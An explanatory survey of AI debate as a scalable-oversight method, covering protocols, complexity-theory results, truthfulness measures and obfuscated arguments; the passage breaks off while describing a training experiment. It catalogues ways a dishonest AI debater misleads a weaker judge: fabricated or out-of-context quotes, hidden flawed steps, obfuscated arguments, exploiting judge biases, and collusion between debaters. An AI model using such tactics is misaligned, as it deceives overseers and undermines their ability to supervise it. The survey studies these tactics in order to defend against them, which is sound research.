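# Whether AI debate reduces misleading arguments as models get stronger and inputs get longer

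## How AI debate works and what the question asks

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that a debater would find it hard to defend a lie against an equally capable opponent with a strong incentive to expose it.

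Debate is meant to address a weakness in ordinary training. Developers commonly have people rate a language model's answers, then reward the model for giving the kind of answer that rates well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true from false, this trains the model merely to sound truthful. Researchers call the remedy they are looking for scalable oversight, meaning supervision that stays accurate as systems become more capable than their supervisors. Whether debate is scalable depends on what happens as models get stronger and inputs get longer, and both phrases can mean several different things.

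### One question under three protocols

In an invented short story, Mara, a technician, walks out of a polar station the night before a supply ship arrives. The question is why she leaves. Answer A is that she fears a fever aboard the ship. Answer B is that she has fallen out with Oren, the station commander. A is correct. Two AI debaters can read the story, while the judge has only the question and the two answers. Researchers call this arrangement information asymmetry and the story the source text.

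Both debaters open at the same time. The debater for B quotes Mara: "I'd sooner freeze than eat with Oren again." The debater for A quotes a radio message in which the ship's surgeon reports two deaths from fever. In the next round, the debater for A quotes the rest of the sentence about freezing, "and Oren laughed until the soup went cold", which shows that it was a joke between friends. The debater for B then argues that Mara never heard the surgeon's message. The debater for A responds by quoting the line right after the message, in which Mara takes off the headset. The judge picks A. The transcript is everything the debaters said before the judge's decision. Its quotations are called verified quotes because software has matched them word for word against the story, so the judge knows the words appear there.

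The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. A coin toss decides which answer, in this example B. On the same question, the consultant presents the line about freezing. The judge is suspicious and asks whether anything else happened that night, and the consultant mentions a routine radio call. Nobody supplies the rest of the sentence about the soup, and the judge picks B. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) points out that when no contrary evidence turns up, the judge can't tell an honest consultant who has none from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

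Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, with a model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. This design also makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating consultancy amounts to showing that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

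The other comparison is direct answering, in which the judge gets the question and the two answers but no AI arguments. When the story is hidden, the judge can only guess, and may well choose the quarrel because it is a plausible reason to storm out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also includes a version in which the judge reads the source text, which gives a rough idea of how well that judge could do with all the information. Direct answering is much harder to beat when nothing is hidden, because the judge can try to work out the answer alone, as with a maths problem.

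Experimenters usually assign the sides, as in the story about Mara. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues instead let each debater state its own answer, allowed the two to agree, and stressed that nobody has to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a newer format that is closer to the original, in which one AI, the proposer, produces an answer and defends it, while a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) uses "multi-agent debate" to mean a different technique, in which models discuss until they agree and no judge decides.

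### Why lying might lose

The proposal rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

What turns the claim into a reason for honesty is the reward. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses. A debater that lets a lie pass pays for it. (Some versions give the two debaters shares that add up to one. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a problem-solver earns the fraction *r* of the judge's votes and its critic earns 1 − *r*. The best strategies are the same.)

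A toy calculation, simpler than anything in the original paper, shows when debate rewards honesty. It assumes that the judge believes a lie unless the opponent refutes it, and that an honest opponent has probability *q* of producing a refutation the judge accepts. Two honest debaters of equal skill each win half the time, and so do two liars. A liar who meets an honest opponent wins with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is above one half, honesty is the better policy against either kind of opponent, and training that rewards winning should push both debaters towards it. If *q* is below one half, the same training teaches them to lie. *q* depends on both the opponent's ability to find the flaw and the judge's ability to recognise it, and nothing guarantees that the two improve at the same rate.

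Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of attack and reply until one side has no answer left, so the judge never sees a full list of considerations such as beaches, prices and weather. If both sides chose their best moves, that one line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. A short debate might therefore settle a very large question, an intuition that complexity theory makes precise.

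The argument holds only if the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this condition. The debaters must also remain opponents. If the judge rewarded both whenever it judged both to be honest, they could collude on a consistent set of lies, because the judge has no independent test of honesty.

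### Four kinds of misleading argument

A debater might win with the wrong answer by misleading without lying. At least four kinds of misleading argument matter here, and an opponent is more useful against some than others.

The crudest kind of misleading argument is a fabricated fact. The debater for B claims that Mara strikes Oren in the final scene, though no such scene exists. The opponent can deny it, but a judge who cannot read the story has only one AI's word against another's. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater could invent an entire alternative story in which the wrong answer is correct. Their software verifies a quotation only if it matches the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization, so the judge sees a made-up quotation marked as unverified.

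Quote-checking can't catch a true quotation taken out of context, such as Mara's line about freezing, but the opposing debater can supply the rest of the sentence. Whole arguments can mislead in the same way. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that when human debaters argued over physics puzzles in experiments at OpenAI in 2019, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer.

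A debater can also build a chain of steps with a hidden flaw. Suppose the surgeon's message is dated day 40, and the station's door log has Mara leaving on day 39. The debater concludes that she left before the message came, so the fever cannot be her reason. Both dates are in the text, but the ship and the station count days from different starting points. A word that changes meaning between steps can also hide a flaw. A careful opponent will catch a flaw in a chain of three steps. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that neither debater can find the false one.

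Rhetoric can also exploit a judge's biases, for example when the case for B is twice as long as the case for A and is written with complete confidence. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, favoured answers in certain positions on the page, and sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to. People also have biases, including belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking. The claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute offers little protection against it, because an opponent can't refute length or confidence. A critic can use them just as well against a correct answer. Experimenters therefore rely on other remedies, such as word limits and showing each debate twice with the answers swapped.

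### Which capability, which length

"As models get stronger" can refer to the skill of the debaters, the skill of the judge, or the capability gap between them. If the debaters improve and the judge stays the same, the gap widens, which is the case that matters for supervising systems more capable than we are. If both improve together, the gap may hardly change, and a better result could come entirely from the better judge. Elasky and colleagues measure the gap by having the debater and judge each solve the task alone. In one of their pairings, the debater solves 73.7% of programming problems and the judge 65.2%. In another, the debater solves 62.5% of abstract visual puzzles and the judge 12.5%. Both pairings put a stronger debater before a weaker judge, but gaps of 8.5 and 50 percentage points make them very different tests.

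Debater skill is ambiguous because solving a problem and persuading a judge are separate abilities. Information asymmetry, where the debaters know things the judge doesn't, is a further complication. Irving and colleagues recommended it in 2018 because AI systems were then weaker than humans at most tasks. In their words, it replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". When the debate is about a story the judge hasn't read, the judge may be as clever as the debaters, and one good quotation can supply the missing information, but it can't make up for weaker reasoning.

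Input length has a similar problem, because it may refer to the length of the source text, the answer in dispute, or the debate transcript, and these can vary independently. Irving and colleagues discuss questions and answers too big to show a person, such as a question about a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or an answer that is a 100-page report on monetary policy. In both cases the debaters reveal only small parts to the judge. They also worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. Khan and colleagues used stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), answers short enough for a multiple-choice test, and transcripts of at most 900 words. If the stories were ten times longer and the transcripts stayed the same length, the judge would have no more to read but would see a much smaller share of the evidence. Michael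 and colleagues report that their debaters could reveal up to 1.8% of a story per round.

### Three measures

Debate could reduce misleading arguments by leading debaters to make fewer of them or judges to believe fewer of them. When experimenters assign one side the wrong answer, every debate contains a case for a falsehood, so only the judge's response can improve.

Judge accuracy, the most common measure, is how often the judge picks the correct answer. For consultancy, experimenters average it over consultants arguing for the right answer and consultants arguing for the wrong one. Accuracy means little unless we know how the judge would have answered without hearing the arguments. Direct answering measures this baseline, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does so by recording judges' beliefs before the debate begins. A protocol can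 also produce high accuracy without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever answer an AI volunteers. In their check on school maths problems, the AI volunteered the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would score above 90%.

A persuasiveness rating records how good a debater is at winning, whether or not it is right. Researchers borrow the Elo system from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

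$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so a debater with that lead wins about 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues had debaters play each other on both sides of every question, so that nobody gained an advantage from being assigned easier answers, and then chose the ratings that best fitted the results. This method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, which is useful because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

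Truth advantage does require the answer key. It treats each debater as two players, one arguing for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, and subtracts the incorrect player's rating from the correct player's. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a similar measure that also works for consultancy, based on the probability the judge assigns to the AI's answer. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, their score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means that the protocol rewards the AI more for telling the truth than for lying, so the score is relevant to whether training would lead the AI to make fewer misleading arguments.

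A model can become more persuasive without increasing its truth advantage. Suppose a model has a rating of 150 when it argues for correct answers and 50 when it argues for incorrect ones. When it debates a copy of itself, the correct side has a 100-point lead, so the judge should be right about 64% of the time. If the model becomes 100 points more persuasive on both sides, it will usually beat its old version, but in a debate against a copy of itself the judge should still be right about 64% of the time. For debate to protect the same judge better as models get stronger, the truth advantage has to grow along with persuasiveness. For debate to cope with longer inputs, the advantage has to persist when the source text gets longer but the transcript doesn't.

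## What theory proves about long inputs

Computer scientists have proved that a judge can settle a dispute about a very long input while reading almost none of it, if two capable debaters have read all of it. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it rests on one small fact that the judge can check. The proofs rely on assumptions that fit tables and computer programs much better than stories, contracts or reports.

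### Finding one wrong row among a million

In one example, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, have read a whole table of 2^20 (1,048,576) payments, one per row. The judge hasn't read it but can look up any single row. The debate is about the sum of the payments. Alice says it is 50,000,900. Bob disputes this because the true total is 50,000,000.

In each round, Alice must state a separate total for each half of the disputed rows. The judge checks only that the two figures add up to the one Alice gave before. Bob then names one half as wrong, and the next round is about that half alone. The debate might go like this:

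| After round | Rows in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 50,000,900 | 50,000,000 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 26,000,900 | 26,000,000 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 13,000,500 | 13,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51,220 | 51,000 |
| 19 | 2 | 115 | 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 75 | 60 |

Alice can put the whole error in one half, spread it over both, or overstate one half and understate the other, but at least one half must be wrong, because two right halves would add up to the right total. Bob can therefore always name a wrong half, and after 20 rounds the dispute is about one row. The judge looks it up, finds 60 where Alice said 75, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every half Bob could name would be right, and so would the last row.

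The judge has read 40 subtotals, done 20 additions and looked up one row. Doubling the table adds one round, so a table of 2^30 rows, more than a billion, takes 30 rounds. This is called logarithmic growth, because the logarithm of a number (to base 2, as throughout this section) is how many times you can halve it before you reach one. Both debaters, however, have to go through the entire table, because Bob can't tell which half is wrong without adding up the rows.

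The debate has to get longer as the table grows, though only slowly. After three rounds, 131,072 rows would still be in dispute. Alice could shorten the debate to two rounds by stating totals for 1,024 blocks of 1,024 rows each, so that Bob names a block and then a row, but the judge would have to add up 1,024 figures in each round. A transcript of fixed length can therefore guarantee the right total only for tables up to a certain size.

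### What debaters with unlimited computing power can settle

Irving and colleagues used the same halving to count the primes below 2^n. Alice states the count, Bob names the half of the range where it is wrong, and after about n rounds the judge tests a single number. Debate over a long simulation works in much the same way, with Alice stating the simulation's state at the end and at the midpoint.

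Irving and colleagues' general theorem shows that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. "Polynomial" here means that the judge's number of steps and the debate's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps, roughly 2^n. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

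The theorem comes from adding one statement at a time. A judge with no help can answer only what the judge can work out alone. If Alice may offer a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can handle solutions with flaws that only Bob would spot, and every further reply extends the range. For a claim *q* and a judge *H*, Alice wins under optimal play if

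$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement *x*₀ so that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge accepts the claim. Every problem in PSPACE has this form by a standard result, so the proof takes two lines.

The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but in practice we have to use whoever is available. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and they leave open whether humans reach that level. They also call these results "analogies only", since no real AI has the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes for both debaters.

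A judge doesn't always need two AIs. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, his proof works only when the whole computation has a precise mathematical description. Human judgement has no such description, so theorists treat it as an oracle, which answers questions but which nobody can look inside. The debate theorem still holds when the judge consults an oracle, but Shamir's doesn't.

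Irving and colleagues stress that for a huge question, such as the one about the picture of the sky, revealing small parts works only if the revealed part can't be a lie. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then each named a digit and took turns revealing real pixels, six in all. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, that fell to 74.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and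 colleagues suspect this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would need a stroke.

### Keeping the honest debater's work affordable

Defending a true claim might take exponentially many steps, and an honest debater with limited computing power would then lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this for a narrower class of problems. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less. The honest debater has the advantage even over a liar with unlimited computing power.

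The theory starts from a procedure of *T* steps that careful people could in principle follow to check the answer. Some steps are mechanical and others require human judgement. One example is checking a legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. The checker has to judge whether every passage is right, and no developer can pay experts to do that for each contract a model writes in training.

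One protocol applies the halving to the procedure. Alice states what the computer's memory would contain at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step remains for the judge to check. In another protocol, Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge reads only that step and the material it depends on. This version uses cross-examination, which lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that can't see one another's answers.

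The table gives the work up to constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory the procedure needs, *l* is the length of one question to a human, and *K* measures how strongly small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer.

| Protocol | Each honest debater | Judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the procedure | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a constant number |
| Writing it all out, then pointing to one step | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a constant number |
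| Going step by step, when people's judgements vary | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

For a procedure of a million steps, log *T* is about 20. A human has to read the same number of sentences however long the contract is. Because Alice has left nothing out, Bob only has to run the procedure once and look for a step that doesn't match.

The protocol for varying judgements addresses a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. In a simulation with random events, a liar could choose events that are each plausible but together very unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make Alice state a probability at each step. Both debaters contribute to the random number that decides what happens next, so neither can rig it. In their example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. She leaves one out as badly designed and puts the chance that a person would agree at 3/4. If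 Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The guarantee is weaker here, since an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking a majority vote can raise that rate. The method saves the judge work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, and in the worst case *K* is as large as *T*.

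The judge's reading stays short only because Alice has written an enormous amount. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a computer program. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### How little the judge has to read

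A judge need not read much of a long debate transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the amount of reading separately from the transcript's length. They consider functions that take *n* bits (zeros and ones) and return yes or no. A function's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right answer whenever the honest debater plays well. The transcript itself can be any length.

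The upper bound comes from the method of writing out every step. A circuit is a computation made of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If a circuit with *s* gates computes the function, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log *s* bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. The total is log(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

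There is also a lower bound on how many bits the judge must read. The value of each bit can determine which of two places the judge reads next, so across all possible debates, a judge who reads *k* bits has fewer than 2^k places to read. If every one of the input's *n* bits can affect the answer, those places must include all of them, so *k* must be at least log *n*. Theorists write this as Ω(log *n*), meaning at least some constant times log *n*. Letting the judge choose places at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers the minimum by no more than three bits.

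The main theorem is that a judge who reads only O(log *n*) bits (at most a constant times log *n*) can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not its contents. An ordinary debate can be converted into one that needs this little reading if Alice also writes out each step of the judge's reasoning about the debate, Bob points to a wrong step, and the real judge checks only that step.

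An input of a million bits needs at least around 20 queries, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this number is enough however complex the problem. If the judge's reasoning takes a circuit of *s* = *n*³ gates, the bound of log(*s*) + 3 comes to about 63. A judge could easily read 63 bits, but Alice would have to write down 10^18 gate values for the judge to pick them from. She would also need an exact description of how the judge reasons, which nobody has for a person or a language model. The 2026 paper lists such judges as an open problem, along with debaters of limited power and whether debates between real language models show logarithmic scaling.

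### When Bob can't find the flaw

In the payments example, Bob finds the wrong half by doing arithmetic. When Alice hasn't written out her argument in full, finding the false step can take far more computing than making it up did, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the false step.

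Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support an assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses immediately if he is right.

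For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. If being wrong about every sub-claim in a set would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob finds the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total, which is called the sensitivity, *ρ*. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims Alice has wrong form such a set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

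Alice then splits the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and after *d* rounds the judge checks one small claim. Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/*ρ*^d. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch it about 99% of the time. If every claim splits into 99 parts, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take 99³, or 970,299, checks.

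The protocol covers the same problems as its predecessor, prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. Its guarantee now holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. In the new one, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer than *ρ*^d queries if human judgement is a black box, so they call theirs instance-optimal.

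It doesn't help with the table of payments. A total is right only if both halves are right, so *ρ* is 2, and over 20 rounds a Bob who had to guess would reach the row with the error once in 2^20 debates. Random picks work when the evidence is redundant, but Bob has to know where the error is when the answer depends on a single row or comma.

If the evidence is redundant enough, the judge may not need an opposing AI. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. For computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of answers are wrong, they replace debate with a single AI and a judge who spot-checks its work. They also explain why this fails for fragile computations, in which one wrong answer can change the result, so the judge would have to check every answer. An opponent who can point to the error saves the judge the most work in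 these cases.

### Where ordinary documents differ from tables

The results on debate rely on different combinations of four assumptions: the debaters play optimally, the judge is reliable on small questions, claims split cleanly into parts, and nobody can forge the context they reveal. Of these, the assumption of clean splitting fits documents least well. You can total a table by adding the totals of its two halves, but you can't work out why a character leaves a polar station by adding a reason from the first half of the story to one from the second. In a contract, a definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a clause on page 90, so nobody can judge either half alone. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it isn't clear whether it works in general.

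Debaters can split the reasoning instead of the document, as the doubly-efficient protocols do, but then each step must have one definite meaning. In experiments by Barnes and colleagues, human debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, so they couldn't refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts. The dishonest debater could then claim to have meant whatever was convenient once the other side attacked. Barnes and colleagues invented cross-examination as a remedy, because a debater with no fixed meaning in mind will tend to give different answers when separate copies of that debater face the same question. They report that it seemed to help.

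Some questions about documents need no splitting. If Alice falsely says that a contract never limits the supplier's liability, Bob only has to quote the clause that does, whether the contract is ten pages long or ten thousand. Questions that depend on a single passage are the closest that ordinary reading comes to looking up a row.

Verified quotes largely ensure that the revealed context is genuine. But a sentence, unlike a row in a table, can change meaning when quoted out of context, as with Mara's remark about freezing. Supplying the missing context takes up part of the transcript, and the theorems don't account for genuine evidence that misleads without it.

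Short passages also make it less safe to assume that the judge is reliable on small questions. The protocol for varying judgements handles people who disagree at random, but not a mistake that most people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contains a partial fix. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. It is hard to decide which questions to measure that fraction against. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally meet, yet wrong about most of those at the end of a debate, because trained debaters choose what reaches the judge and may steer towards that 1%.

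Whether debaters can play well enough depends more on the question than on the document's length. A debater who reads carefully will probably find an answer that is in one passage. But if the answer takes a long chain of inference, a debater may know that their opponent is wrong without knowing where the error is. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play only approximately optimally will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead, and admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

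## Theoretical ways an honest debater can lose

An honest debater may know that the opponent is lying and still lose if they can't show the judge where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found this problem while running debates between people, and much of the later theory tries to avoid it.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The physics puzzles in these debates involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The dishonest side kept finding tricks, and Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules to stop them. They made both sides list their claims and pursue one objection at a time to deal with evasion. To prevent stalling, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

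Another rule protected debaters who admitted to being unsure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If 98% is right, a judge who rewards the forecast closer to the outcome will pick the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence heavily. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 fewer when it is false, so the honest debater averages about 0.09 points more.

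"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" offered no fix for obfuscated arguments, which have many steps and a flaw that neither debater can locate. Even when both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that a number this size is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 is composite and offers a test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and therefore has none at all. One of those two claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number by repeatedly halving the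 range, and no published method can factor it in a practical time. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that they don't know which one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof counts for more. In the physics debates, they found no such difference that the honest debater could use. The dishonest arguments there followed a simple method that doesn't require the debater to know where the argument fails. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that their answer follows from it, then defends the sub-claim in the same way.

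Suppose Alice's argument needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, but one is false. If Bob has no idea which, checking one at random gives him a 1% chance of finding the flaw. He would have to check 50 of them to have an even chance.

The judge also learns very little from a check that finds no flaw. If the judge initially thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flawed step, finding no flaw in one randomly chosen step raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 50.3%.

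Long honest arguments can look like misleading ones, so the judge can't distrust every long argument. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at the end points was between probabilities of 96% and nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

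Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a false one, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong. This is a much weaker result than the PSPACE theorem. With debaters limited to polynomial time, they say, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims that a judge can check from a single written proof using some random choices.

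Alice may be unable to write out every step, as she does in doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI can check is short. An AI may also have learned from data to recognise the right answer, as an experienced doctor recognises a disease. Its reasons may then have little in common with an argument that a layperson can follow, so they won't help it find a flaw in that argument.

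Making both debaters more capable may not solve the problem. They would find more flaws, but they could also build bigger arguments. If hiding a flaw is inherently easier than finding one, the dishonest debater keeps the advantage at every level of ability, and obfuscation gets worse as debaters become more capable. Longer inputs make it worse only when they require longer arguments, as when the answer depends on hundreds of scattered facts.

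### Letting Bob estimate instead of search

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the next round she breaks that sub-claim down, and the process repeats until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. Alice therefore chooses where to attack, as Bob did in earlier protocols, and she has to show that Bob's estimate is wrong.

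The game is zero-sum, and a simplified bet shows how the rewards work. Suppose Bob gives a sub-claim a probability of 0.7 and Alice says this is too low. She wins 0.3 points from Bob if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.7 points to him if it is false. Her average gain is the true probability minus Bob's, so she gains only if she knows something he has missed.

Suppose the argument has 100 sub-claims, one of them false. Bob gives every sub-claim a probability of 0.99, which is just low enough to allow for one false sub-claim, and so for a false conclusion. To defend her argument, Alice has to find a sub-claim for which 0.99 is wrong. But she doesn't know where the flaw is either, and any sub-claim she picks has a 99% chance of being true. Her average gain is therefore zero, and Bob wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

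Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. He finds them by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself, which requires her strategy to be fixed. The guarantee therefore applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all 100 of her sub-claims, and all of them are true. Bob can still make the conclusion seem false by giving each sub-claim a probability of 0.99. Alice can object that this is too low, but only by 0.01, and human judgement is rarely that precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities don't greatly affect whether the conclusion is true. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs only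 60 of the 100 sub-claims. Bob would then have to give them an average probability below 0.6 to make the conclusion seem false, and Alice could win about 0.4 points by betting on any sub-claim she knows to be true.

In the example of a large change to a program, Alice can supply so many overlapping tests that Bob may doubt each one and still think the code probably works. If the code fails in a way neither can identify, he can assign low probabilities throughout, and she can't say which one is unreasonable.

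A lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it less safe. An honest Bob still beats a false argument, but the judge will also reject true arguments that are delicate. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but she may not be able to find one. She also has to know the right answers to the sub-claims she relies on, which Irving stresses is essential. Otherwise, one could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that always appears to have plenty of independent evidence.

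An early version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, joined as authors, and fixed it by changing the definition to use each sub-claim's probability on its own.

The remaining problem grows with the length of the argument. With 100 necessary sub-claims, Alice has to prove Bob wrong by a margin of 0.01, and with 1,000 the margin shrinks to 0.001. A more capable Alice might do better because she could find stable arguments that a weaker one would miss.

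### Trying to train Alice and Bob

The theorem describes debaters who have already found good strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to teach language models such strategies with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters, and Alice opened by claiming that a given answer was correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human who judges the last sub-claim.

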